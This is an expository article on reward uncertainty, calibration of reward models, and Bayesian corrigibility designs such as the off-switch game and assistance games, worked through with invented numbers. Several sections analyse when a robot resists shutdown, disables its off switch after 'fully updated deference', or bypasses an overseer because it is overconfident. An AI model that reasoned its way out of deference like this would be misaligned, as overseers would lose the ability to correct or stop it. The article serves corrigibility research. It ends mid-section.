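# Calibrated reward uncertainty in deep networks and the Bayesian agent designs that rely on it

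## What it means for a network to be uncertain about a reward

Reward uncertainty is an artificial agent's uncertainty about which outcomes the people it works for want. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a single reward function, which gives outcomes numerical scores, and trains the agent to maximise it. Several proposals for safer or more efficient agents instead give the agent a probability distribution over candidate reward functions. The agent's caution, or its willingness to experiment, then depends on how spread out that distribution is. The arguments for these proposals mostly assume that the distribution is correct. Deep neural networks only approximate it, so the practical value of each proposal depends on how much error in the distribution it can tolerate.

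### An agent that can act or ask

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a program that manages a computer network and proposes a route change without knowing whether the operator would approve. The correct behaviour may be to explain the trade-off and ask for confirmation. Whether it is depends on a probability, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the operator cares mainly about speed or mainly about stability. The change is worth 10 to an operator who cares about speed and −20 to one who cares about stability, and leaving the route alone is worth 0. Asking uses up 1 unit of the operator's time, after which the operator approves the change only if it is a good one. If p is the agent's probability that the operator cares about speed, then:

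- making the change is worth 10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20
- asking is worth 10p − 1
- doing nothing is worth 0

The agent should do nothing when p is below 0.1, ask when p is between 0.1 and 0.95, and go ahead without asking when p is above 0.95.

The distribution matters because the agent can ask. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues point out in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) that an agent that can learn nothing more about its reward behaves the same if its designer replaces the distribution with its average. At p = 0.9, the average value of the route change is 7, so an agent that knew only this average would make the change, even though asking is worth 8.

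### Prior, likelihood and posterior

To arrive at p, the agent starts from a prior, the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing data. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data if a given hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by its likelihood and rescales the products to sum to one. The result is the posterior, the distribution over hypotheses after seeing the data.

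Suppose an agent thinks its operator is equally likely to care about speed or stability. An operator who cares about speed picks the faster of two routes 90% of the time, and one who cares about stability picks it 30% of the time. The agent watches the operator pick the faster route once. Multiplying each prior by the likelihood of that choice gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for speed and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for stability, so the posterior probability of speed is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75. A second such choice raises it to 0.90 and a third to about 0.96. The agent should still ask after two observations and act after the third.

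Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour by applying Bayes' rule to whole reward functions. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) writes this as P(R|D) ∝ P(D|R)P(R), where R is a reward function and D is the set of demonstrations. The likelihood assumes that the demonstrator takes each action with probability proportional to exp(c·Q), where Q is the action's long-run reward under R and c is the agent's confidence in the demonstrator's competence. When c is large, a single observed action changes the posterior substantially.

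With only two hypotheses, one can calculate the posterior in a single line. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the posterior over realistic reward functions generally cannot be computed analytically, so practitioners use an approximate posterior in its place. *Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks* (2021) points out that decisions that maximise expected utility under an approximate posterior are not guaranteed to be optimal.

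The harm from this error depends on whether it changes what the agent does. Suppose the agent wrongly believes that stability-minded operators pick the faster route only 10% of the time. After one observation, its probability is 0.90 when it should be 0.75, but it asks either way, so the error does no harm. After two observations, its probability is 0.99 when it should be 0.90, so it acts when it should have asked and loses 1 unit on average. A worse case is an operator who cares about neither speed nor stability but about something else, such as a contract with one carrier. This is called misspecification because the truth is not among the agent's hypotheses. The two probabilities still sum to one, and more data can make the agent very sure of something false.

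### Disagreement between annotators, and answers that nobody has rated

For language models, the data are mostly judgements by annotators who read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Suppose 60% of a thousand annotators prefer a thorough answer to a short one. More labels would fix that share more precisely but would not push it towards 100%. This is aleatoric uncertainty, randomness in the label that more data of the same sort would not remove. If no annotator has seen a certain kind of answer, such as a legal argument laid out as computer code, the network's guess about it may be far off, and a few hundred labels would correct it. That is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data or knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster who can be very certain that the chance of rain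 is 50%, or very unsure of her estimate of 20%.

A single probability cannot distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two separately trained networks both give 0.6 for the thorough answer, but for the legal argument one gives 0.95 and the other 0.25. Both averages are 0.6. A common decomposition, which *RewardUQ* (2026) sets out for preference labels, splits the variance of the label into the average variance within each network (aleatoric) and the variance between the networks' predictions (epistemic). These are 0.24 and 0 for the thorough answer, and 0.1175 and 0.1225 for the legal argument, with the same total of 0.24. An agent that can ask has far more to gain from asking about the legal argument, because the reply would remove about half of its uncertainty.

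Two networks that learned from the same data can agree on a wrong answer, and the epistemic term, which measures their disagreement, is then zero when it should be large. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) examines the version of the aleatoric-epistemic split that uses entropy instead of variance. It argues that with finite data, the epistemic term is only an estimate of how far uncertainty would fall with unlimited data, and sometimes a very bad one. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites evidence that existing estimators of this kind drop to near-random performance when labels are noisy, and preference labels are very noisy.

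The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that someone who knew a coin's full physical state could predict a toss better than chance, even though coin tosses are the textbook example of randomness. Similarly, *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. For example, if the developer records each annotator's profession, part of the 60/40 split may become predictable.

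### From comparisons to a reward model

A reward model is a network that developers train on comparisons, by people or by other AI systems, to score outputs. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

p(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. With only two options, the exponential rule for demonstrators above reduces to the same sigmoid curve. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)) over the data, where y⁺ is the answer the annotator chose and y⁻ the one rejected. A comparison has a loss of 0.31 if the network scores the chosen answer 1 point higher and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point lower, in which case training adjusts the weights more strongly. If annotators split 60/40, training moves the gap between the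 scores towards 0.41, where the sigmoid equals 0.6.

This loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. Two reward models can therefore rank everything identically while their scores differ by 100 points, and using the spread of scores across several models to measure uncertainty would count that offset as disagreement. *RewardUQ* includes a penalty that keeps scores centred on zero to address this, and says practitioners often overlook this step.

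The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the label is random and the reward behind it is a fixed function, so all uncertainty about the reward itself counts as epistemic. Some researchers add noise to the reward as well. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a set of reward functions to represent disagreement among annotators. The share of functions that favour an answer should match the share of annotators who favour it. An agent that mistook this disagreement for its own ignorance would keep asking a question that has no single answer.

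### Calibration, and a worked error

Since nobody can inspect the true posterior, researchers mostly check a network's probabilities against outcomes. A predictor is calibrated over a set of cases if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example that of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. The standard summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the fraction of correct predictions, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size.

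Here is an invented reward model on 1,000 comparisons. "Confidence" is its probability that the annotator chose the answer it scores higher.

| Confidence | Comparisons | Share correct | Gap | Gap × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 500 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

The ECE is 0.06, and the model is overconfident in its most confident predictions. Guo and colleagues found this pattern in the image classifiers of their time, and found that rescaling the network's outputs with a single extra parameter often corrected it. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that some families of networks are both highly accurate and well calibrated, while *Calibration in One Go* (2026) still describes networks as often miscalibrated.

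The invented model has an easy repair too. Replace 0.80 with 0.70 and 0.95 with 0.80, and the ECE on these comparisons is exactly zero. But suppose half of the comparisons concern computer code and half concern medicine:

| Repaired confidence | Code, correct | Medicine, correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 200 of 250 (0.80) | 100 of 250 (0.40) |
| 0.70 | 120 of 150 (0.80) | 90 of 150 (0.60) |
| 0.80 | 90 of 100 (0.90) | 70 of 100 (0.70) |

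The ECE is 0.15 within each subject. The model is underconfident about code and overconfident about medicine, and the errors cancel when the two subjects are pooled. An agent that acts without asking whenever its confidence reaches 0.75 would act on 100 medical comparisons and get 30 of them wrong.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proposed a stricter standard, multicalibration, which requires a predictor to be calibrated on every group in a chosen collection. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) applies it to predictors of faults in language-model output, such as hallucination and reward hacking, with groups defined by features such as the prompt's topic. Multicalibration covers only the chosen groups, and nobody can list in advance the odd outputs that an agent will find once it starts to optimise against a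 reward model.

Calibration is also weak evidence that a predictor is useful. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, note that a predictor which always gives the average is perfectly calibrated. In the example, 670 of the 1,000 comparisons are correct, so a constant confidence of 0.67 has an ECE of zero even though it doesn't distinguish easy cases from hard ones. The order of the answers in a comparison is arbitrary, so *RewardUQ* sensibly counts each comparison in both orders. On such a set, a reward model that has learned nothing and gives every answer the same score always predicts 0.5 and is perfectly calibrated.

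Calibration does simplify the decision. Gopalan and Hu show that someone with only a calibrated forecast should use the same threshold as someone with the best possible forecast. The thresholds of 0.1 and 0.95 in the route example would still apply, provided the probabilities are calibrated over the cases the agent meets.

### A calibrated network need not hold a posterior

Exact Bayesian updating provides a form of calibration. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved that a coherent Bayesian forecaster expects to be well calibrated. As Oakes (1985) explains, "expects" here means with probability one according to the forecaster's own initial prior. In the route example, if half of all operators care mainly about speed, then 75% of those who pick the faster route once are of that kind, which matches the agent's posterior. If only a fifth of them do, the true figure is 43%, and an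 agent with the 50/50 prior is badly overconfident even though it updates correctly. Even with the right prior, the guarantee holds on average over operators and not for any particular one, a limit that *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) states for Bayesian inference in general.

Whether a forecaster expects to be calibrated also depends on feedback. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, found that a forecaster who learns every earlier outcome before the next forecast always expects to be calibrated. Without that feedback, on a set of exchangeable events (ones whose order carries no information), the forecaster expects it only if the events look independent. Rewards can easily fail this condition. Suppose 100 similar route changes for one operator are either all good or all bad, and the agent gives each a 0.75 probability of being good and hears nothing back. The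 observed frequency will be 100% or 0%, even though 0.75 was the right probability.

Passing a calibration check is weak evidence that an algorithm's posteriors are exact. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) tests inference software by repeatedly drawing a true value from the prior, simulating data from it and computing a posterior. If the posteriors are exact, their average equals the prior. In the route example, the posterior for "speed" is 0.75 after a fast choice, which happens 60% of the time, and 0.125 after a slow one, so the average is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5, which matches the prior. But an algorithm that ignores the data and always returns 0.5 also passes this check. *Benchmarking Simulation-Based Inference* (2021) calls returning the prior a realistic failure mode.

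A low expected calibration error (ECE) on a test set is weak evidence that a network is uncertain about a reward, because ECE measures how well predicted probabilities match labels. A single network with one fixed reward function can reach a low ECE after rescaling, even though it holds no distribution over rewards. Two reward functions that agree on every test comparison may also disagree about an unusual input, such as a legal argument written as code. An exact posterior would treat both as possible, but the test set contains no case that would show whether the network does.

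### The designs and their stand-ins

Four agent designs rely on the posterior. In the off-switch game, a robot lets a human stop it because the human's choice is evidence about a utility that the robot does not know. In an assistance game, a person and a machine pursue the same reward, but only the person knows it at the start, and the machine learns about it from the person's actions. A pessimistic agent chooses actions using a low or worst-case estimate over the hypotheses it still considers plausible. Thompson sampling draws one hypothesis at random from the posterior and takes the action that is best under it. Theorists judge it by its regret, the total reward lost compared with always taking the best action.

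Papers on Bayesian agents usually don't specify where the agent's distribution over rewards comes from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) has its robot estimate the human's utilities "through some machine learning model", and warns that a model which fails to account for uncertainty risks disabling its own off switch. Deep learning offers three main candidates for producing the distribution. A deep ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same task, whose disagreement measures uncertainty. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. An epistemic neural network takes an extra random input, the epistemic index, and the variation of its output with that index represents epistemic uncertainty, including how its errors on different inputs are correlated.

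## The off-switch game: how deference depends on the robot's uncertainty

The off-switch game is a model of a robot that must decide whether to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built it to examine the argument that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to resist shutdown, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. In the game, the robot has a reason to accept being switched off because the person's choice is evidence about the reward. The strength of that reason depends on the robot's posterior, so the game can be used to find which errors in a posterior matter.

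### The game and the incentive to defer

The robot is considering one action, which is worth U to the human. The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot wants whatever is best for the human. It moves first and has three options:

- act at once, without giving the human a say, which yields U
- switch itself off, which yields 0
- propose the action and wait, after which the human either approves it (U) or switches the robot off (0)

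Let π(U) be the probability that the human approves an action worth U. Waiting is then worth E[π(U)U], where E is the average over the robot's belief. Without the human, the best the robot can do is max(E[U], 0). The difference is its incentive to defer:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

The robot waits if Δ is positive. If Δ is negative, it acts when E[U] is positive and switches itself off when E[U] is negative.

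The robot gains from waiting only if the human's choice depends on U. Suppose the robot thinks the human approves half of all proposals regardless of their merit. Waiting is then worth half of E[U], which is never more than the larger of E[U] and 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare being switched off by such a human to being struck by lightning, which carries no information about whether the action was good.

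### A human who never errs

Suppose the human approves the action exactly when U is at least 0. Waiting then yields U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, which is max(U, 0). This is always at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0, and Δ is never negative. If the robot assigns nonzero probability to both positive and negative values of U, Δ is strictly positive.

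The proof holds for any belief, true or false. A robot that is wrongly 99.9% sure that its action is good still prefers to wait, because waiting carries no penalty and the human might know better. Overconfidence shrinks the incentive to wait but cannot reverse it. If the robot is completely certain, Δ is 0 and the robot is indifferent between waiting and its best option without the human.

A Gaussian belief shows how fast the incentive shrinks. Let μ be the mean of the robot's belief and σ its standard deviation (the symbol stood for the sigmoid function in the last section). Let φ be the standard normal density and Φ(x) the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. A standard result gives

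E[max(U, 0)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)

If μ is positive, acting is worth μ, and subtracting it turns the first term into −μΦ(−μ/σ), because Φ(x) − 1 = −Φ(−x). If μ is negative, the alternative is worth 0 and the first term already equals −|μ|Φ(−|μ|/σ). In both cases

Δ = σφ(μ/σ) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/σ)

The average value of the human's veto, Δ, is about 0.396 when μ = 1 and σ = 2, and about 0.004 when μ = 1 and σ = 0.5. Suppose that asking reduces the payoff by 0.01 because it takes the human's time. A robot with σ = 2 still asks, while a robot with σ = 0.5 acts without asking. If the correct σ is 2 but a badly trained network outputs 0.5, the robot saves 0.01 by not asking and gives up 0.396 on average.

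The assumption that the robot can ask the human without penalty is therefore important. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) note in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that the main results of the original game depend on it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* shows that if messages carry any penalty, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational human. It concludes that people who value the off switch should not penalise the robot for asking.

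### A human who sometimes errs

Real people make mistakes, and some can't judge when a robot should be switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. When the robot allows for human error, an overconfident belief can give it a negative incentive to defer.

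Suppose the action is worth +2 with probability p and −4 otherwise, and the human makes the right decision 90% of the time. The robot's options are:

- acting is worth 2p − 4(1 − p) = 6p − 4
- waiting is worth 0.9 × 2p − 0.1 × 4(1 − p) = 2.2p − 0.4
- switching off is worth 0

At p = 0.8, waiting is worth 1.36 and acting is worth 0.80, so the robot waits. A robot that believes p is 0.98 computes 1.756 for waiting and 1.88 for acting, so it bypasses the human. The two values are equal at p = 3.6/3.8, or about 0.947.

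If the true probability is 0.8, a robot that believes it is 0.94 is badly overconfident but still waits for the human, so its error does no harm. A robot that believes it is 0.98 acts without waiting, and does 0.56 units worse per decision than if it had waited. The share of decisions that end in the harmful outcome also rises from 2% to 20%, because the human would have stopped nine out of ten bad actions.

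The range of beliefs at which the robot defers depends heavily on how reliable it thinks the human is:

| Human's accuracy | Robot waits when p is between |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 and 1 |
| 99% | 0.02 and 0.995 |
| 90% | 0.18 and 0.947 |
| 70% | 0.46 and 0.82 |
| 50% | never |

A robot that underrates a competent human can therefore bypass her even when its belief about the action is correct. At p = 0.9, it should wait for a human who is right 90% of the time, but it will not if it thinks she is right only 70% of the time.

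*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs et al., 2017) extends this calculation to any belief about U. The robot's choice depends on five numbers: the probability that U is positive, its average when positive, its average when negative, and the human's accuracy in each of the two cases. Acting beats waiting when the benefit that the human would wrongly block is larger, on average, than the harm she would rightly block. A network's approximate posterior can therefore have the wrong shape without changing the robot's choice, as long as errors in the five numbers don't reverse this comparison. When harm is rare, its probability is the hardest of the five to estimate, and a confident robot's decision depends on it most.

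### The formula for a Gaussian belief

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err mostly when little is at stake. Their human approves with probability π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more random choices. This is the Bradley-Terry curve from the last section, applied to a choice between the action and switching the robot off. Their Theorem 2 states that for a Gaussian belief,

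Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′ is the slope of the approval curve, so E[π′(U)] measures how strongly the human's approval responds to the value of the action. C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The formula follows from a property of Gaussian variables, E[Uπ(U)] = μE[π(U)] + σ²E[π′(U)]. Subtracting max(μ, 0) keeps the σ² term and changes the μ term to −μ times the probability of a veto when μ is positive, or −|μ| times the probability of an approval when μ is negative.

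The first term is what the robot gains because the human's corrections are not random. It grows with the variance of the robot's belief, so an overconfident robot understates it. The second term is what the robot would lose if the corrections were random.

The theorem holds for other smooth approval curves, and π(U) = Φ(U) gives simple numbers. This human approves an action worth 1 unit 84% of the time and an action worth 2 units 98% of the time. For a mean of 1, the incentives are:

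| σ | Probability that U is negative | Δ, human never errs | Δ, human errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.396 | 0.318 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | −0.020 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.004 | −0.126 |

Mistakenly cutting σ from 2 to 0.5 leaves the robot with a tiny incentive to defer to a perfect human, but makes it willing to give up something to avoid being overruled by this fallible one.

In these examples the modeller assigns the robot a belief. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* instead has the robot learn its belief using a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. In the paper's running example, the robot learns how much butter a person likes in risotto from 8 and then 30 comparisons between recipes. The exact posterior is not Gaussian, so the paper approximates it with a Gaussian process and derives the robot's choices from the approximation. If the person's choices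 are noisy, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even when its single estimate of the utility is wrong. The paper therefore warns about models that ignore uncertainty.

### Too much uncertainty

Making a robot extremely uncertain is a poor remedy for overconfidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude in their Remark 2 that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. In their model, the designer knows how preferences vary across customers, and the robot receives a noisy estimate of what its own customer wants. They varied the standard deviation of the robot's belief and measured the average value the robot produced. Value was highest when the standard deviation matched that of the true Bayesian posterior. Raising it further strengthened the robot's incentive to defer but made it less useful, and the loss was steeper when the robot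 had four or eight actions to choose from instead of one.

Overconfidence and underconfidence need not be equally harmful. In the example with a human who is right 90% of the time, a robot that believes the probability is 0.98 when it is really 0.8 loses 0.56 per decision. A robot that believes 0.8 when the truth is 0.98 asks unnecessarily and loses 0.124. With these payoffs, a designer who distrusts a network's calibration should err towards too much uncertainty. If the human's time were more valuable or a bad action did less harm, it could be better to err towards too little.

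### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

A robot in an assistance game (originally called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL) has an incentive to obey a shutdown command because the command gives it information about which actions are valuable. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) argues that this incentive is not robust to misspecification. It constructs scenarios in which a mistake in the set of reward functions, such as a programmer's error, removes the incentive.

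For example, suppose a robot considers it equally likely that its action is worth +1 or +2, but the action is actually worth −4 because it breaks a contract that the programmer forgot to represent. If the robot thinks the human never errs, Δ is 0. If it thinks she errs 10% of the time, acting has an expected value of 1.5 and waiting 1.35, so it bypasses her. Watching her veto similar actions would not help, because the robot would attribute every veto to human error. Both hypotheses predict the same 10% rate of vetoes, so Bayes' rule leaves their probabilities unchanged.

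A deep ensemble can produce the same failure. If every network in the ensemble gives a harmful action a positive value, the robot's belief contains no possibility that the human is right to stop it. (The networks would also need a value for being switched off, because scores learned from comparisons have no fixed zero.)

One reply is to reserve some probability for the possibility that all of the listed hypotheses are wrong. If the robot gives 5% to an unspecified harm worth −4, acting is worth 1.225 and waiting 1.2625, so it waits. Any probability above 4% would have been enough. A veto then raises the probability of the unspecified harm from 5% to 32%. This helps, but the designer has to choose both the probability and the size of a harm that nobody has described, and with a less reliable human 5% might be too little. Carey suggests looking for systems that follow shutdown commands under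 weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified module works correctly rather than that an entire prior is correct, but also describes difficulties with the simple ways of doing this.

### Fully updated deference

The entry *updated deference* on the forum LessWrong raises a different objection. The robot defers because the human knows something about its goal that it doesn't, but it might do even better by observing her until it has learned whatever she knows. Once it has fully updated on that information, it has no further reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede in their conclusion that a robot with other sources of information may have an incentive to disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself.

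In the example with p = 0.8, waiting for a human who is right 90% of the time has an expected value of 1.36. If the robot could disable the switch and then learn U exactly by watching her, it would act only when U is positive, which is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. It would give up as much as 0.24 in expected value to do this. If the human were always right, waiting would also be worth 1.6, and the robot would gain nothing by disabling the switch.

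One reply is that a robot that really has learned U will do what the human wants, so her veto could only be a mistake. Another, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make in a footnote, is that a robot can know her preferences without knowing U. It may know exactly what she wants but be unaware of a fact about the world that makes its plan disastrous, so it still has a reason to let her intervene.

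The robot may also learn less from watching people than the objection assumes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that a single action leaves the robot unsure of the human's goal if the action is also optimal under another goal. For example, suppose two goals are equally likely. The first has one optimal action, and the second has two, including that one. Even if the human always chooses optimally and picks at random between equally good actions, seeing the shared action raises the probability of the first goal only from 1/2 to 2/3.

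None of these replies covers the case where the truth was never among the robot's hypotheses. The robot then updates until it is sure of something false and loses its reason to defer just when the human most needs to correct it. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) discusses a dispute over this argument between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. It caricatures such a robot as one that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. The objection is strongest when combined with Carey's: whether learning is harmless or dangerous depends on whether the prior includes the truth.

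### Robots that avoid asking

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) questions the assumption that the robot wants to learn. The proof that Δ is never negative resembles I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation, provided that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. An agent may refuse free information if it gives extra weight to worst cases, because the information might mislead it, or if it works with ranges of probability instead of exact ones. Real agents can only approximate exact updating, so they also have reason to doubt their own updating. Neth argues that an agent with any such doubt will face some situation in which it should refuse to learn.

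Every agent that relies on a neural network's approximate posterior is in that position. But in the off-switch game as defined above, the human's veto takes effect automatically, so the robot doesn't have to interpret it. Neth accepts this and notes that doubts about updating matter in a version where the robot hears the human's answer and then decides for itself.

His other objection applies even when the veto is automatic. In the example, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice always answers correctly, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because she approves 90% of the time and those bookings are worth 45 on average. But she might answer wrongly because of a noisy line, a lie or self-deception. If she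 does so with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob books without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%.

In Neth's example, the robot tolerates much less human error as it becomes more confident. In an earlier version, which Neth takes from Stuart Russell, the value lies between −40 and 60, so Rob is 60% sure that Alice wants the hotel. Booking is worth 10 and asking is worth 18 − 26ε, so Rob keeps asking until Alice's error rate ε reaches about 31%. Raising his confidence from 60% to 90% cuts the error rate he will accept by a factor of 25.

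Neth agrees that a robot with good reason to distrust an answer should not defer to it, provided the robot's prior is reasonable. The same reasoning looks terrible if the prior is strange, and a correct prior over human preferences may be as hard to specify as a correct reward function, which is the problem the game was supposed to avoid. Neth also argues that misleading signals are too common to assume that failures will be rare, and that even a single failure could be irreversible.

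Neth is right that nobody can guarantee deference without assumptions about the prior. But a roughly correct prior can be enough, because the robot doesn't need an exact posterior. Its belief only has to stay on the correct side of a threshold such as 0.947. This is still difficult for a network, because it has to be accurate about probabilities close to 1, where a few percentage points determine whether the robot asks the human.

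### Information that only the robot has

In the original game, the human is assumed to know everything relevant to U. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption and find that a robot may bypass a perfectly rational human even when the robot's beliefs are correct.

In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, which are equally likely, and the robot doesn't. The robot has code that is equally likely to suit only the old version ("legacy") or only the new one ("modern"), and it alone can see which. Running the code has these payoffs:

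| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always asks first, a person with version 1.0 expects an average payoff of −1 and refuses, while one with version 2.0 expects an average of +2 and approves. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The players do better if the robot asks only about modern code and runs legacy code without asking, which raises the expected payoff to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of strategies does as well.

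They also prove that a robot can always defer without loss if it knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't. Between the extremes, the effect of information is hard to predict. The robot may defer less often when the human has more information, when the robot has less, or when they have a limited channel for messages.

The robot's bypass benefits the human on average, but she can no longer stop legacy code from running, and the arrangement is good for her only if the robot's probabilities and payoffs are correct. Full communication is a better solution. Garber and colleagues show that if either player can pass on everything it has seen, the other can safely make the decision alone. If the robot tells the human which code it has, she approves only the two matching cases, and the payoff rises to (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

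### Deference without uncertainty

A designer can also reward deference directly. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proposes a robot with five separate utility functions, which reward deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The functions have a strict order of priority (a lexicographic order). Nayebi adds them together, with weights chosen so that a loss on a more important function outweighs any possible gain on the less important ones.

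The deference function gives +1 for waiting and −1 for acting unilaterally or switching off. In the example with the 90% human, a robot that believes p is 0.98 would gain 0.124 in task utility by bypassing her. Under Nayebi's weights, this gain can never offset the drop from +1 to −1. The robot waits even if it is certain that its action is good, so its deference no longer depends on a posterior over preferences. Nayebi proves that every optimal policy in the one-round game waits, whatever information each side has. In the file-deletion example, the robot could wait and truthfully report which code it has.

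The design relies on other assumptions instead. If a network learns the five functions, the probability of a failure is at most C(ε₁ + 4ε₂), where ε₁ measures how far the robot's planning falls short of optimal, ε₂ is the error in the learned utility, and C shrinks as the gaps between the weights grow. The paper's abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, but the theorem requires ε₂ to bound the error on every possible history. Developers usually measure average error on test data, which provides no such bound, and a robot that optimises the learned functions may steer towards the histories where they are most wrong. Nayebi acknowledges that the remaining risk comes from data coverage and evaluation quality.

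Nayebi proves that a robot's obedience does not imply that the human benefits, nor the reverse. To guarantee a benefit, he assumes that the human switches the robot off whenever her information suggests that the action is worse than shutdown. The human who is right 90% of the time does not meet that condition. At a true probability of 0.98, Nayebi's robot gives up 0.124 per decision by deferring to her, and it would also wait for the toddler's approval.

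## Assistance games with a learned belief about the goal

In the off-switch game, the robot proposes one action and the human makes one choice. An assistance game covers a whole task, during which the robot learns the goal by watching the human. Each observation changes the robot's belief, so a mistake in how it interprets human behaviour can grow from step to step.

### The game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined the game formally. The shared reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), depends on the state s, the human's action a_H, the robot's action a_R, and a parameter θ that represents the goal. Both players know the prior distribution of θ, but only the human sees its value. The robot gains from learning θ, and the human gains from teaching θ to the robot, because they share the reward.

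Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the human and robot can play optimally even if the robot uses only the current state and its posterior over θ to choose its actions. But a robot that keeps no other record of the human's past behaviour can't go back to it to correct a bad posterior.

### Updating on noisy choices

Suppose a person is building a house and wants either a flat roof or a pitched one, and the robot considers these equally likely. Each block she places fits one of the two roofs. A block that fits the roof she wants is worth 1 to her, and the other kind is worth 0. She chooses each block with probability proportional to exp(c·Q), the rule for noisy demonstrators from the first section, so she places one that fits the roof she wants with probability σ(c), where σ is the sigmoid.

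If c is 0.5, she places a fitting block 62% of the time, so one block that fits a flat roof raises the robot's belief in a flat roof to 0.62. Each further such block multiplies the odds by e^c, or about 1.65. If the robot wrongly assumes that c is 2, it multiplies them by 7.4 instead.

| Blocks in a row that fit a flat roof | Belief in a flat roof, c = 0.5 (correct) | Belief in a flat roof, c = 2 (too high) |
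|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.998 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.9997 |

When her first three blocks all fit the same roof, she wants the other roof 18% of the time, but the overconfident robot estimates that chance at 0.25%.

The wrong c matters when the robot can wait before choosing a roof. If the robot merely had to pick one, the wrong c would do no harm, because both robots always favour the same roof. Suppose that finishing a roof is worth +1 if it is the right one and −5 if it isn't, so the robot should act only when its belief in that roof exceeds 5/6. The robot with the correct c waits for four blocks in a row. The overconfident robot finishes the roof after one block, which is worth −1.27 on average. The wrong c does harm early on, because with enough blocks both robots would become sure of the right roof.

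### People who teach

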